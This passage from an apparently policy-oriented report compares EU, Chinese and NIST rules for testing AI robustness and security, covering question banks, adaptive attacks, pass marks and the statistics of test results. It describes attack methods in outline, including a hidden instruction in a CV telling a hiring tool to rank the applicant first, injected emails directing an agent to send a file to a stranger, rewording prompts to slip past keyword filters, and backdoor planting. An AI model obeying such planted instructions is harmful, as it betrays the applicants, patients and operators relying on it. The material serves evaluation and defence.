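Buscemi and colleagues base most of these checks on an audit manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, and cite none of the 24029 series for them, so the list covers failing servers better than unfamiliar images. None of the checks deals with feedback loops, although Article 15(4) does.

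Several of the "tests" also require less than the name suggests. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the provider exposed the system to extreme conditions. The table sets no minimum result, so a provider could satisfy the wording even if its system failed the test. However, the mapping is not meant to be exhaustive or prescriptive, and an assessor could add a threshold.

### Recovery and updates in the American and Chinese texts

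NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations monitor systems in use and check that these systems can fail safely, especially when operating beyond the limits of their knowledge. Monitoring plans should also cover incident response, recovery and changes to the system. The framework addresses many of the same issues as Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act and lets each organisation decide how quickly a system should recover.

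GB/T 45654-2025 is firmer about backups than either text. Clause 6.6 requires providers to have backup mechanisms and recovery strategies for data, models, frameworks, tools and other components. Assessors look for the relevant documents, backup files and logs, and confirm that either nothing abnormal has happened or the provider recovered in good time.

The standard sets no maximum recovery time and doesn't require a trial recovery. A chatbot provider that has never had a failure could therefore pass without ever restoring a backup. Chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately shut down part of a service and watch what happens, would show whether the backup works.

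Clause 5.4 requires providers to have a safety strategy for model updates and a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after important updates. Assessors check for a record of each repeat assessment. The standard doesn't define "important", so a provider has some freedom to decide which updates count.

The repeat assessment mainly helps detect new risks in the chatbot's content. The test questions must cover every language the service supports, but the standard doesn't mention dialects. After an update, the chatbot could be much worse at understanding a rare dialect and still pass, as long as its answers were harmless.

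Conditions can also change without an update to the system. Suppose a provider doesn't update its chatbot for a year, and users start asking about a new tenancy law. Clause 5.4 would not require a new assessment. Clause 5.3 requires the provider to monitor and evaluate the chatbot regularly, but it requires action only on safety issues, and an outdated answer about rent might not count as a safety issue. Under NIST's broader advice, the provider should notice that the chatbot no longer performs as intended.

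### Other Chinese standards

Other Chinese standards may deal with robustness more directly. GB/T 42888-2023, which Code of China lists in English as *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), took effect on 1 March 2024. Its title covers machine learning algorithms in general, so it could apply to the X-ray classifier, which GB/T 45654-2025 excludes. "Security" is again a translation of *ānquán*, so the title does not limit the standard to deliberate attacks. However, the title does not establish that assessors must test an algorithm on noisy or unfamiliar data. The same uncertainty applies to GB/T 45225-2025, a newer national standard for evaluating algorithms.

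*Robustness evaluation specification for artificial intelligence systems for content security detection*, a much narrower document, provides clearer evidence of direct testing. CFEII, a Chinese electronics industry federation, published it on 22 December 2023. Its first part covers systems that detect prohibited content in images and includes a clause on grading the test samples. A chatbot provider might use such a system to filter generated pictures. However, the specification is an association standard, not a national one, and GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't refer to it, so a provider can meet the national requirements without testing its filter this way.

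## How tests against deliberate attack are designed

A tester who tries the X-ray classifier on blurred images picks a disturbance that hospitals are likely to meet, whereas an attacker looks for whichever image the classifier handles worst and can change tactics after every failure. To imitate an attacker, a tester has to decide which inputs to start with and how hard to search for ones the model handles worse. TC260 recommends prepared banks of questions, and CEN's draft has a clause on testing. NIST's taxonomy prescribes no test but discusses what tests can and can't establish.

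### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Suppose a company has 1,000 stored prompts that try to make its chatbot help with fraud. The chatbot complies with 20 of them, an attack success rate of 2%. If $s(p)$ is the chance that prompt $p$ succeeds, a fixed set of $n$ prompts measures an average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(p_i)$$

An adaptive attacker only needs the best prompt:

$$\max_{p \in P_B} s(p)$$

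Here $P_B$ contains every prompt the attacker could find within a budget $B$ of time, money and queries.

These two figures can differ widely. Suppose the company got its 2% by blocking messages that contain any of 50 suspicious phrases. The stored prompts use those phrases, so the filter stops nearly all of them. A blocked attacker may succeed on the second attempt by rewording the request, and can then reuse the new wording. Even if an attacker learned nothing from failures and each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

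*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports that developers' claims for their defences repeatedly fail under stronger attacks.

The results of adaptive tests depend heavily on the people who run them. If a team finds a prompt that works, the chatbot certainly has that weakness, but if the team finds nothing, the chatbot may be strong or the team may have lacked skill or time. So two laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

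Software can put a bank of 2,000 questions to a chatbot overnight, so the provider can easily repeat the test after every update. If the same questions produced 30 risky answers in March and 90 in April, the update probably made the chatbot worse. The provider can't compare an adaptive team's results this way, because the team itself may have improved between March and April. A question bank also covers subjects that an attacker with one goal would ignore.

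Fixed tests are less reliable for comparing different models. Talluri lists the reliability of fixed test suites among five points on which published findings conflict, because new attacks can reverse the order in which a suite ranks the models. A provider has good reason to use both kinds of test, with the fixed test bank as a routine check and an adaptive team at longer intervals.

### China's question banks

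GB/T 45654-2025 takes the fixed approach. Its Appendix B describes three question banks. The sizes below come from CSET's translation, and the last column shows the sum of the minimums for the individual risks or topics.

| Bank | Minimum size | Coverage | Minimum per risk or topic | Sum of these minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 50 for each of 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,130 |
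| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks | 20 | 340 |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | 500 | 13 topics | 20 | 260 |

The 17 risks that get the most questions cover discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values", which includes incitement, extremism and false information. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 questions in the largest bank as it likes. The provider also needs written procedures and criteria for recognising each risk in an answer, so that assessors have some basis for agreeing.

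All three banks must cover every language and type of content the service offers. Appendix B doesn't state whether the minimum for each risk applies to each language separately. If it applies to all languages combined, a provider with ten languages could reach the total with 200 questions in each, or about six per risk.

The must-answer bank prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. Such a chatbot would get a perfect score on the must-refuse questions but be useless. The 13 topics include China's political system, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Developers might be tempted to block all questions on such sensitive subjects, and the bank lets assessors detect this, for example if a chatbot won't give the date of a well-known battle.

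Appendix B makes an exception for specialised models. A medical chatbot's must-answer bank can omit Chinese history, but its must-refuse bank must then include it. The chatbot is expected to decline even harmless questions about Chinese history.

Providers should update all three banks at least once a month. Appendix B doesn't set a minimum number of new questions, so replacing a single one might be enough. A provider that replaced every question, though, couldn't compare April's result with March's. It could avoid both problems by keeping, say, 1,500 questions unchanged, replacing the other 500, and recording the results for each group separately.

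The standard also allows providers to train a model on the same questions used to test it. Clause 5.1 suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model, then testing it again, but doesn't require the provider to set aside different questions for the assessment. If a chatbot fails 200 questions and the provider fine-tunes it on those 200, it will probably pass next time, but the provider won't know whether it has learned to handle the subject or only those wordings.

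TC260 defines the question bank as including only questions that can make the model produce risky outputs. Read literally, this would exclude a question once the model had learned to handle it, and the provider would have to find another that could still produce a risky output. That would make the bank partly adaptive. But the assessment methods in Appendix B don't include a check of whether the questions can still make the current model produce risky outputs.

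Appendix B also organises the questions by the content they might produce, not by the technique an attacker might use. Providers may include prompts meant to trick the chatbot, and a careful provider would, but 2,000 plainly worded questions could satisfy every minimum in the table.

### Checking China's defences through documents

For malicious inputs and backdoors, TC260 asks assessors only to read the provider's plans and records. It could have asked them to attack the model, since they already check protection against copyright infringement by entering test questions into the service and seeing how it responds.

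A system's records of malicious inputs include only the ones it detected. For example, a chatbot's log might list 400 attacks that its detector stopped in a month, but not the attacks that the detector missed. An assessor who sent the chatbot 100 known attacks could count how many the detector stopped and how many it missed.

The case for relying on documents is stronger for backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase has little chance of guessing it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters the way they often audit open-source software. They also cite a method for planting backdoors that are undetectable in theory, although nobody has yet proved it practical. Even so, an assessor could test the provider's inspection method by planting an ordinary backdoor in a copy of the model, which would show much more than a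 record that an inspection took place.

### The testing clause in the European draft

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 has 13 numbered subclauses in about four pages, while Clause 10, on protective measures, takes up about twelve pages. Only the headings of Clause 11 are public, but the clause is probably too short to contain detailed attack procedures. It more likely lists what a provider must decide, do and record.

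Clause 11.2, "Life cycle triggers", presumably covers events that require a test. Obvious candidates are the system's release, retraining and the discovery of a new attack. A new attack can make a system less secure even if the system hasn't changed. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the assessment may change as people develop new attacks. China's repeat assessments follow important updates to the model, so a new attack on an unchanged chatbot wouldn't trigger one.

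After a subclause on types of testing, Clause 11 largely follows the threats in Article 15(5). It has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, and "model or algorithm exploitation". The last probably covers model flaws, the only threat in the Act that doesn't clearly fit under another heading. No heading mentions generative AI, so tests for prompt injection may come under adversarial testing or red-teaming.

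"Poisoning resistance testing" could mean either of two tests, which involve quite different amounts of work. A provider might examine the finished X-ray classifier for signs of tampering, for example by adding small marks to test images and checking whether the diagnoses change. Or it might deliberately poison a copy of the training data, train a second classifier on it, and measure the damage. The word "resistance" fits the second test better, but training a large model again could be very expensive, so the draft may not be intended to require it.

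#### Adversarial tests and the attacker's knowledge

Adversarial testing gets the most space, with separate subclauses on general requirements, choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and the attacker's knowledge. The heading about identifying "relevant" attacks suggests that providers choose them for their own systems. This makes sense because a hiring tool and an X-ray classifier face different attackers, but it creates a risk that providers will leave out the attacks their systems handle worst.

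No heading mentions adaptive attacks. CEN writes in a note to its definition of an adversarial example that attackers rely on "carefully crafting or selecting" such examples. A test would fit this description whether it selected ready-made images from a collection or crafted new ones against the provider's latest defence.

The choice of attacker can change the result enormously. Suppose three testers each try to alter the classifier's diagnosis of the same 100 X-rays:

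| What the attacker has | Diagnoses changed |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 90 |
| Only the outputs, with 1,000 queries per image | 35 |
| Only the outputs, with 10 queries per image | 5 |

All three results could be correct. A provider that reported only the last would make its classifier look very secure, even if it stated that the attacker saw only the outputs. A useful report therefore also gives the number of queries. The technical report on AI security testing from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a separate heading for techniques "requiring full knowledge".

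A white-box test, which assumes the attacker can see the model's parameters, may be realistic even if the provider keeps them secret. AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15, warns that copying a model through queries can make other attacks easier. An attacker who starts with only the outputs can therefore gain much of a white-box attacker's advantage.

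Some providers can't carry out a white-box test. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model usually has no access to the model's parameters. If CEN's allowance for justified alternatives extends to test techniques, the company could document a black-box test and explain why it went no further.

#### Confidentiality tests and combined attacks

The public definitions are more useful for confidentiality tests. CEN names three kinds of attack: model inversion, which reconstructs training data; membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data; and model extraction, which copies the model.

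A tester could check for membership inference by taking 1,000 X-rays, half of them from the classifier's training set, and using the classifier's outputs to identify which were in that set. Random guessing would get about 500 right. If the tester got 700 right, the outputs would contain information about whose scans the developers used, which could expose that a patient was treated at a particular hospital. The definition doesn't specify how many correct guesses would be too many.

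Clause 11.8, "Composite and red-team testing", appears to cover combinations of attacks. A system can do well in separate tests and still fail against a combination. For example, an attacker might extract a rough copy of the X-ray classifier. The system could pass a confidentiality test because the copy is too inaccurate for diagnosis, but the attacker might still be able to use the copy to design altered X-rays that fool the original.

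### A fuller procedure for prompt injection

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide from a software security community, gives the kind of detail that the public headings lack. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* page, the project's founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor and expert in the working group that prepared the European draft prEN 18282. The guide is therefore useful background, but it isn't evidence of what Clause 11 requires.

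For prompt injection, the guide recommends starting with a collection of known attacks and setting aside those whose success wouldn't matter. The tester then adapts the rest to the system. For a hiring tool, the tester might hide in a CV an instruction to rank the applicant first. Generic prompts that ask for offensive jokes would not reveal this weakness.

Each attack should preferably have an automatic success check, such as whether the applicant's rank changed. Some harmful outputs are harder to recognise, so a person or another AI model has to judge them. The tester should send the CV through the same route as a real application, including any filters, and use the same model version and settings as in production. Otherwise the test could leave out a filter that blocks attacks, or include one that real applications bypass.

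The tester also tries variations, such as synonyms or different formatting, and runs the whole test several times because the same prompt can produce different answers. According to the guide, resistance to these variations mainly puts off people who make little effort, because tools for generating them are widely available.

The final judgement depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely the attack is. The guide advises testers to assume that attackers with direct access to the input already know the attacks in the collection. Testers should repeat the exercise regularly, at least before deployment, and reconsider the collection each time.

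This procedure lies between a question bank and a fully adaptive attack. It starts with stored prompts, which someone who knows the system then rewrites. How adaptive the test becomes depends mostly on how much time that person gets.

The guide also recommends separate tests for long conversations, because a chatbot that resists a single malicious message may give way after ten. For agents, which use tools, it advises testers to report how often an attack succeeds, not just whether it did, and to list any threats they didn't test. Neither GB/T 45654-2025 nor Article 15 contains a rule on listing untested threats, although such a list would make a good result much easier to interpret.

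International standards may eventually provide common methods. Portail Qualité listed the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, as still under development in July 2026.

### NIST's advice and test tools

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, doesn't prescribe a particular test. It says that published results on evasion and poisoning routinely can't be compared, because reliable benchmarks are lacking and researchers use different assumptions and methods. It also warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers could do with more time, more resources or better luck.

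Researchers who propose a defence are advised to try to break it themselves. This takes time, and they often do it less thoroughly than they should. They also have a conflict of interest, since breaking the defence would spoil their own result. An independent team would have a better incentive, but would first need to learn how the defence works.

Testers should also measure a defence's side effects alongside its strength. Suppose a new training method raises the X-ray classifier's accuracy under attack from 10% to 70%, but lowers its ordinary accuracy from 95% to 88%. A test that measured only accuracy under attack would favour the new version, but a hospital that rarely faces attackers might prefer the old one. China's must-answer questions apply the same idea to chatbots by measuring how much usefulness a provider has given up for safety.

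Even an excellent test has limits. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Testing can still close off many routes and make an attack too difficult for most people. But Vassilev and colleagues suggest that organisations may also need other precautions when they give a model access to sensitive data or let it take important actions. A company could, for instance, prevent its chatbot from sending email, so that a hidden instruction to send one would matter less.

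NIST also supplies Dioptra, free and open-source testing software that lets users combine a model, a data set, an attack and a defence, then measure how far performance falls. It records the settings, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment. This helps make results comparable, but users still choose the attacks, so two companies can both use Dioptra and test for different things.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on the security of agents. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, its staff described tests of agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework that by Talluri's count has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases of injected instructions. For example, an agent might have to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction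 to send a file to a stranger.

Besides using AgentDojo's existing attacks, the staff worked with red-teamers to develop new ones against the particular model. They concluded that evaluations need to adapt as systems become resistant to known attacks. They also recommended repeating each attack, because an attacker can try more than once. Finally, they recommended reporting results separately for each malicious task, because an agent that usually refuses to send a harmless message but often agrees to run a stranger's program could have a low overall attack success rate and still be dangerous.

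In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on securing agents, including ways to assess their security.

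## Sample sizes, pass marks and acceptance criteria

Someone has to decide whether a test result, such as 931 acceptable answers out of 1,000, is good enough. TC260 has set the pass mark in advance for every public chatbot in China. The European drafts appear to leave much of the decision to the provider, and NIST leaves it to the organisations that build or use the system.

### China's numbers

Clause 5.2 of GB/T 45654-2025 sets a minimum "qualified rate" of 90%. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31 listed risks. Appendix B, which carries the label "for Reference", gives sample sizes and further pass marks. In CSET's translation they are:

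| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% qualified |
| Answers, judged by software such as keyword lists and classifiers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% qualified |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
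| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% qualified |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% qualified |

A chatbot that misses any one of the first four marks fails the assessment of its output.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, on questions that tend to provoke risky answers, so it is less lenient than it looks. If a model just meets the mark and the provider's filter stops nine out of ten risky answers, people who asked such questions would see a risky answer about 1% of the time. The test would be easier to pass if an assessor sent the questions to the finished service with its filters on.

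TC260 also requires the provider to check a sample from each data source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The provider must repeat the check after collection. Assessors later review at least 10% of the records of these checks. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider must update it every week.

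The rule for personal information is much stricter. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items from the training data, and the provider fails if even one contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal ground. If one item in 1,000 broke this rule, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one such item.

### What changed after 2024

Most of these numbers come from TC260-003, the technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It required the model to reach 90% in three checks of 1,000 questions each: one by people, one with keywords and one with a classifier. The 2025 standard merges the keyword and classifier checks into one and keeps the same refusal samples and pass marks.

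The pass marks for training data haven't changed either, but the samples are larger. The sample was 4,000 items from the whole training set in the 2024 document and is 4,000 items of each data type in the 2025 standard. A provider whose service handles text, images, audio and video therefore needs people to check 16,000 items.

TC260-003 stated all the pass marks as requirements in its main text. The 2025 standard keeps only the 90% floor and the 5% limit on data sources there, and moves the refusal marks to the reference methods in Appendix B. Assessors will probably still use the refusal marks, because Clause 5.2 requires the chatbot to refuse some questions and answer all others but does not set an allowed error rate.

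Under the 2024 document, providers had to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now choose the number themselves and announce it.

TC260 also added inspections for backdoors and expanded the malicious inputs that providers must watch for to include data theft and adversarial attacks. It set no pass mark for any of these, so China's numerical pass marks still cover content and refusals, not resistance to a determined attacker.

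### What a score of 90% can prove

Suppose people judge 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers acceptable. The sample is random, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.90 \pm 0.019$$

or about 88% to 92%. A model slightly below the standard can therefore pass by luck, and one slightly above it can fail:

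| True qualified rate | Chance of passing one check |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

These figures assume a very large supply of questions. If the question bank has only the minimum 2,000, the assessor draws half of them, and a model that answers 89% of the bank acceptably has only about a 9% chance of passing. Drawing half the bank measures the model's performance on the bank more precisely, but it doesn't better predict performance on the questions users will ask.

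The software check makes it harder to pass by luck. If the two checks were independent and equally strict, a model with a true rate of 89% would pass both about 3% of the time. In practice, both checks draw on the same question bank, and software that misses risky answers would give a higher score than people would.

Repeating the test raises the chance of passing by luck, and Appendix B sets no limit on the number of attempts at the output test. With five fresh samples, the 89% model would have about a 60% chance of passing the human check at least once.

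An assessor who wanted strong evidence that the true rate exceeds 90% could require about 917 acceptable answers instead of 900. A model at exactly 90% would then pass less than 5% of the time, but a model at 91%, which meets the standard, would pass only about a quarter of the time. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake but would require more human judging.

The refusal results are less precise because the samples are smaller. A chatbot that refuses 285 of 300 forbidden questions scores exactly 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass about one time in ten.

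### When a good average hides a bad case

The qualified rate is an average over 31 risks, so a chatbot can pass while failing completely on several of them. Seven of the risks concern other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health. A bank of 2,000 questions can have as few as 20 on each of these risks, or 140 on all seven. A chatbot that gave a risky answer to all 140 and to nothing else would score about 93% and almost certainly pass. It might also pass the refusal test, because the must-refuse questions don't have to cover these seven risks.

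The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical robustness testing requires testers of neural networks to compare the results in each part of the system's domain with the threshold for that part, so a strong result in one part cannot make up for a weak one elsewhere.

Attackers make averages even less informative. Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. If an attack has probability $p$ of working on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

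$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A report could correctly describe the attacked system as 99% resistant, but that figure applies only to a single attempt.

For an attacker to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about one in 1,950. A tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. That many attempts is feasible with software but not for a small team writing prompts by hand.

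Providers can limit how often someone tries. If a provider suspends an account after five attempts, the attacker's chance of success in the example falls to about 5%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

### What could count as good enough in the EU

The AI Act describes the required level only as "appropriate", so the same score can be enough for one system and too low for another. In the introduction to prEN 18282, CEN relates the level to the system's intended purpose, context of use and foreseeable misuse. CEN also accepts that providers can't eliminate every AI-specific risk, so a system presumably wouldn't fail automatically because of one successful attack in a test.

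According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". A criterion can be objective without being a number that applies to everyone. For protection against altered X-rays, each of these would qualify:

- No more than 1% of attacks may succeed.
- The provider must set a limit before the test and stay within it.
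- The defence must at least halve the success rate measured without it.

Only the first would let a hospital compare two classifiers against the same pass mark. Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is the natural place for such a rule, but the heading doesn't show which kind CEN chose.

CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, the same day as prEN 18282. Its table of contents lists separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks that remain after safeguards and for the overall remaining risk, and an annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. Since prEN 18228 leaves the levels open and providers are meant to use prEN 18282 within their wider risk management, a common pass mark in Clause 11.9 seems unlikely.

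CEN takes a similar approach to accuracy in its draft on computer vision, prEN 18281. The draft warns that a single universal metric would give misleading results, and says that how to interpret a score depends on the context of use and the consequences of error. It also describes the typical values that each evaluation method produces. A buyer could use these values to see whether a score is unusually low for the task, but they are not pass marks.

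CEN's allowance for justified alternatives resembles an option in TC260-003, but the Chinese document required more proof. A provider could use different measures if they achieved the same safety effect, but it had to prove that they were effective, and the assessment still recorded that it did not conform to the provision. CEN's wording allows an alternative only when a technique is not reasonably achievable, but the draft's introduction mentions only justification, not proof of an equal effect. A provider could probably use CEN's allowance to replace a test it can't run, but it is harder to see how the allowance would excuse a poor result in a test it did run.

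Leaving thresholds to providers also means they may set them after seeing how their system performs. The ISO/IEC robustness draft requires a justified threshold, but an organisation that hasn't set one at the start may do so during development, after considering a baseline measurement. A company that has measured 84% accuracy on dark X-rays could then choose a threshold of 80%, knowing that its system meets it. The duty to justify the choice in writing offers some protection against this.

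### Why NIST sets no threshold

Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because they consider this "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". They also deliberately do not address how organisations should weigh the known attacks and the limits of the defences when deciding whether to use a system.

There are also technical reasons for caution. Most defences are supported by experiments rather than proofs, so a good score may not hold against a new attack. A 1% limit on successful attacks would also mean little while companies test against attackers of different strength.

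#### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

A single threshold would also hide the trade-off between accuracy, adversarial robustness and fairness. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems optimised only for accuracy tend to do worse on adversarial robustness and fairness, while systems optimised for adversarial robustness may lose accuracy and fairness. They recommend comparing defences on a graph of accuracy against robustness.

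The X-ray classifier's new training method had this effect. Suppose its developers also produce a third version:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 10% |
| Hardened | 88% | 70% |
| Badly hardened | 86% | 60% |

Nobody should choose the third, because the hardened version is better on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues call such an option Pareto inefficient. Neither of the other two is better in every respect, so the choice between them depends on how the hospital will use the classifier. If a share $q$ of the images comes from attackers, the two versions make equally many correct diagnoses when

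$$95(1-q)+10q = 88(1-q)+70q, \quad \text{that is, when } q = \frac{7}{67} \approx 10\%$$

Few hospitals would expect 10% of images to be attacks, so the standard version looks better by this measure. But an attacker may choose the cases where a wrong diagnosis does the most harm. If each error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the hardened version becomes preferable once attacks exceed about 1% of images. Requiring at least 90% ordinary accuracy would rule out the hardened version, and requiring at least 50% accuracy under attack would rule out the standard one. If both were required, none of the three versions could be sold.

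#### China's cap on wrongful refusals

China's two refusal marks create a related trade-off. Suppose a chatbot gives each question a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. With a low cut-off, it refuses 99% of the forbidden questions but also 11% of the permitted ones, and fails because it refuses too many permitted questions. With a higher cut-off, it refuses 90% and 1%, and fails because it refuses too few forbidden ones. A cut-off that gives 96% and 4% passes. A provider that can't find such a cut-off has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

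The cap is only partly comparable to NIST's trade-off because it measures whether the chatbot answers, not whether the answer is right. A chatbot could give 300 wrong answers to the permitted questions without exceeding it. However, TC260 has decided how much usefulness a provider may give up for safety, which NIST declined to do.

### One medical chatbot under three frameworks

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers patients' questions and tells them whether they need emergency care. Assume that in the EU it is a medical device of a class that makes it a high-risk AI system. A chatbot that gave only general health information might not be high-risk.

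The company's tests give the results in the left-hand column. The other columns show what each framework would do with them.

| Result | China | EU | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 931 of 1,000 answers qualified, judged by people | Passes the 90% mark | No set mark | No set mark |
| 958 of 1,000 answers qualified, judged by software | Passes the 90% mark | No set mark | No set mark |
| 288 of 300 forbidden questions refused | Passes the 95% mark | No set mark | No set mark |
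| 12 of 300 permitted questions refused | Passes the 5% cap | No set mark | No set mark |
| 188 of 200 emergencies recognised | No figure needed | Accuracy must be declared and appropriate | Recommended, with the rate of missed cases |
| 10 of 1,000 hidden instructions followed | No figure needed | Must be appropriate; criterion not public | The organisation decides |

The chatbot passes all four Chinese output marks. The company also needs the training data results, records of its measures for accuracy, backdoors and malicious inputs, and the extra protective measures for medical services. The two risks specific to such services carry little weight in the score. If the test included only the minimum of 40 questions on them, a chatbot could fail all 40 and still score about 98%.

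The missed emergencies matter most in the EU. A recognition rate of 94%, measured on 200 cases, has a confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. If 1,000 of the chatbot's users have an emergency each month, it would miss about 60 of them, with a range of about 30 to 90. Under prEN 18228, the company would already have set its own limit on missed emergencies, based on how often harm could occur and how severe it could be. If that limit were 20 a month, the company would have to improve the chatbot or add a safeguard, such as telling everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance. That safeguard would catch more emergencies but also send more healthy people to hospital.

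On 4 September 2026, DIN published a German and English version of the draft standard ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language systems. The draft could help the company test accuracy by measuring how often the chatbot recognises an emergency, but no required score is mentioned in the published scope.

The chatbot followed 1% of the hidden instructions, and whether that is acceptable depends on who could be harmed. A patient who hides an instruction in a document he uploads may get bad advice himself. Someone who plants one in a leaflet that the chatbot consults for every patient could affect thousands of people, and would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The company would also need results for the accidental problems covered by Article 15(4), such as misspelled symptoms or a failed server.

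A US company that followed NIST's advice would not have to meet any of these figures. It would report the uncertainty of each result, compare versions of the chatbot on accuracy and resistance to attack together, and decide how much risk to accept.

### The case for fixed numbers and for risk-based criteria

With a fixed pass mark, the company knows before it starts that 899 acceptable answers are too few and 900 are enough. Assessors may still disagree about individual answers, but not about the mark, and managers under commercial pressure to launch cannot lower it. Regulators can compare companies and raise the mark for everyone as models improve.

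A fixed pass mark does not reflect how much harm each failure causes. In the Chinese test, an insulting remark about accountants and a text promoting terrorism each count as one unqualified answer. The same 90% mark applies to a service that writes birthday poems and to one that advises patients. Providers also have little incentive to exceed the mark, and those that train their models on the test questions can reach it without making the service much safer.

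Risk-based criteria directly account for the severity of errors. The medical company can tolerate many clumsy answers but very few missed emergencies, and the provider of the X-ray classifier can set different limits for missed tumours and missed rib fractures. Such criteria also suit a field where test methods are still immature, because a number written into a standard could be outdated before the next revision.

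But a provider that sets its own limit has an interest in setting a generous one. Suppose two companies develop chatbots that would each miss 60 emergencies a month. If one company set its limit at 20 and the other at 100, only the second can launch without further work. The more careful company is worse off unless someone outside challenges its competitor's limit. Small companies may also lack the medical and statistical knowledge to set a defensible limit.

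Standards bodies could combine the two approaches by fixing what depends less on the use, such as the confidence level, the number of attempts and the rule that providers must write down their limits before testing. The acceptable level of harm could vary with the system, perhaps with an absolute ceiling for the gravest failures. The Chinese standard already mixes fixed and flexible rules. It sets a 90% floor for all chatbots and near-zero tolerance for unauthorised personal information, but for medical, financial and other sensitive services it adds only a duty to take protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk". The standard attaches no number to that phrase, so Chinese assessors face much the same question as European ones for the services where mistakes could do the most harm.

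## Who runs the tests and what follows from failure

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system often tests it with no outside check before launch, and is legally responsible if it does not meet the requirements. In China, the provider of a public chatbot tests it first, and a regulator then decides whether the public may use it. No general US law requires companies to follow NIST's texts, so a failed test has consequences only if a contract, a sector regulator or a state law imposes them.

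### From test to market in the EU

After Article 15 of the EU AI Act starts to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, a company that wants to sell one in the EU must set up a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures that cover, among other things, which tests the company runs and how often. The company records the test results in the technical documentation and then carries out a conformity assessment, the formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements.

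A company that develops a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. It checks its procedures, examines its documentation and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No one outside the company has to test the tool against hidden instructions first.

Some providers need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. Diagnostic software such as the X-ray classifier normally needs one under EU medical device law, and the same assessment covers the AI Act's requirements. Providers of biometric systems such as remote face recognition may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, but must go to a notified body if there are none to follow. The delay to the Article 15 standards could therefore force these providers to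 pay for an outside assessment they might otherwise have avoided.

Notified bodies get access to the training and test data, and they must run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them. If other ways of checking have failed, they can also ask for the model's parameters, which would make a white-box test possible.

If the hiring tool fails in the company's laboratory, the company can fix it and test again without telling anyone. If it fails after launch, the company must correct the problem, withdraw the tool or disable it, and national authorities can order this if the company doesn't. The maximum fine for a large company is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

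### What a cited standard changes

According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, an authority might suspect that applicants can manipulate the hiring tool by hiding text in their CVs. If the company had followed a cited cybersecurity standard, the authority would have to show that the tool still fell short of Article 15. If it had not followed one, the company would have to show that its own measures were good enough.

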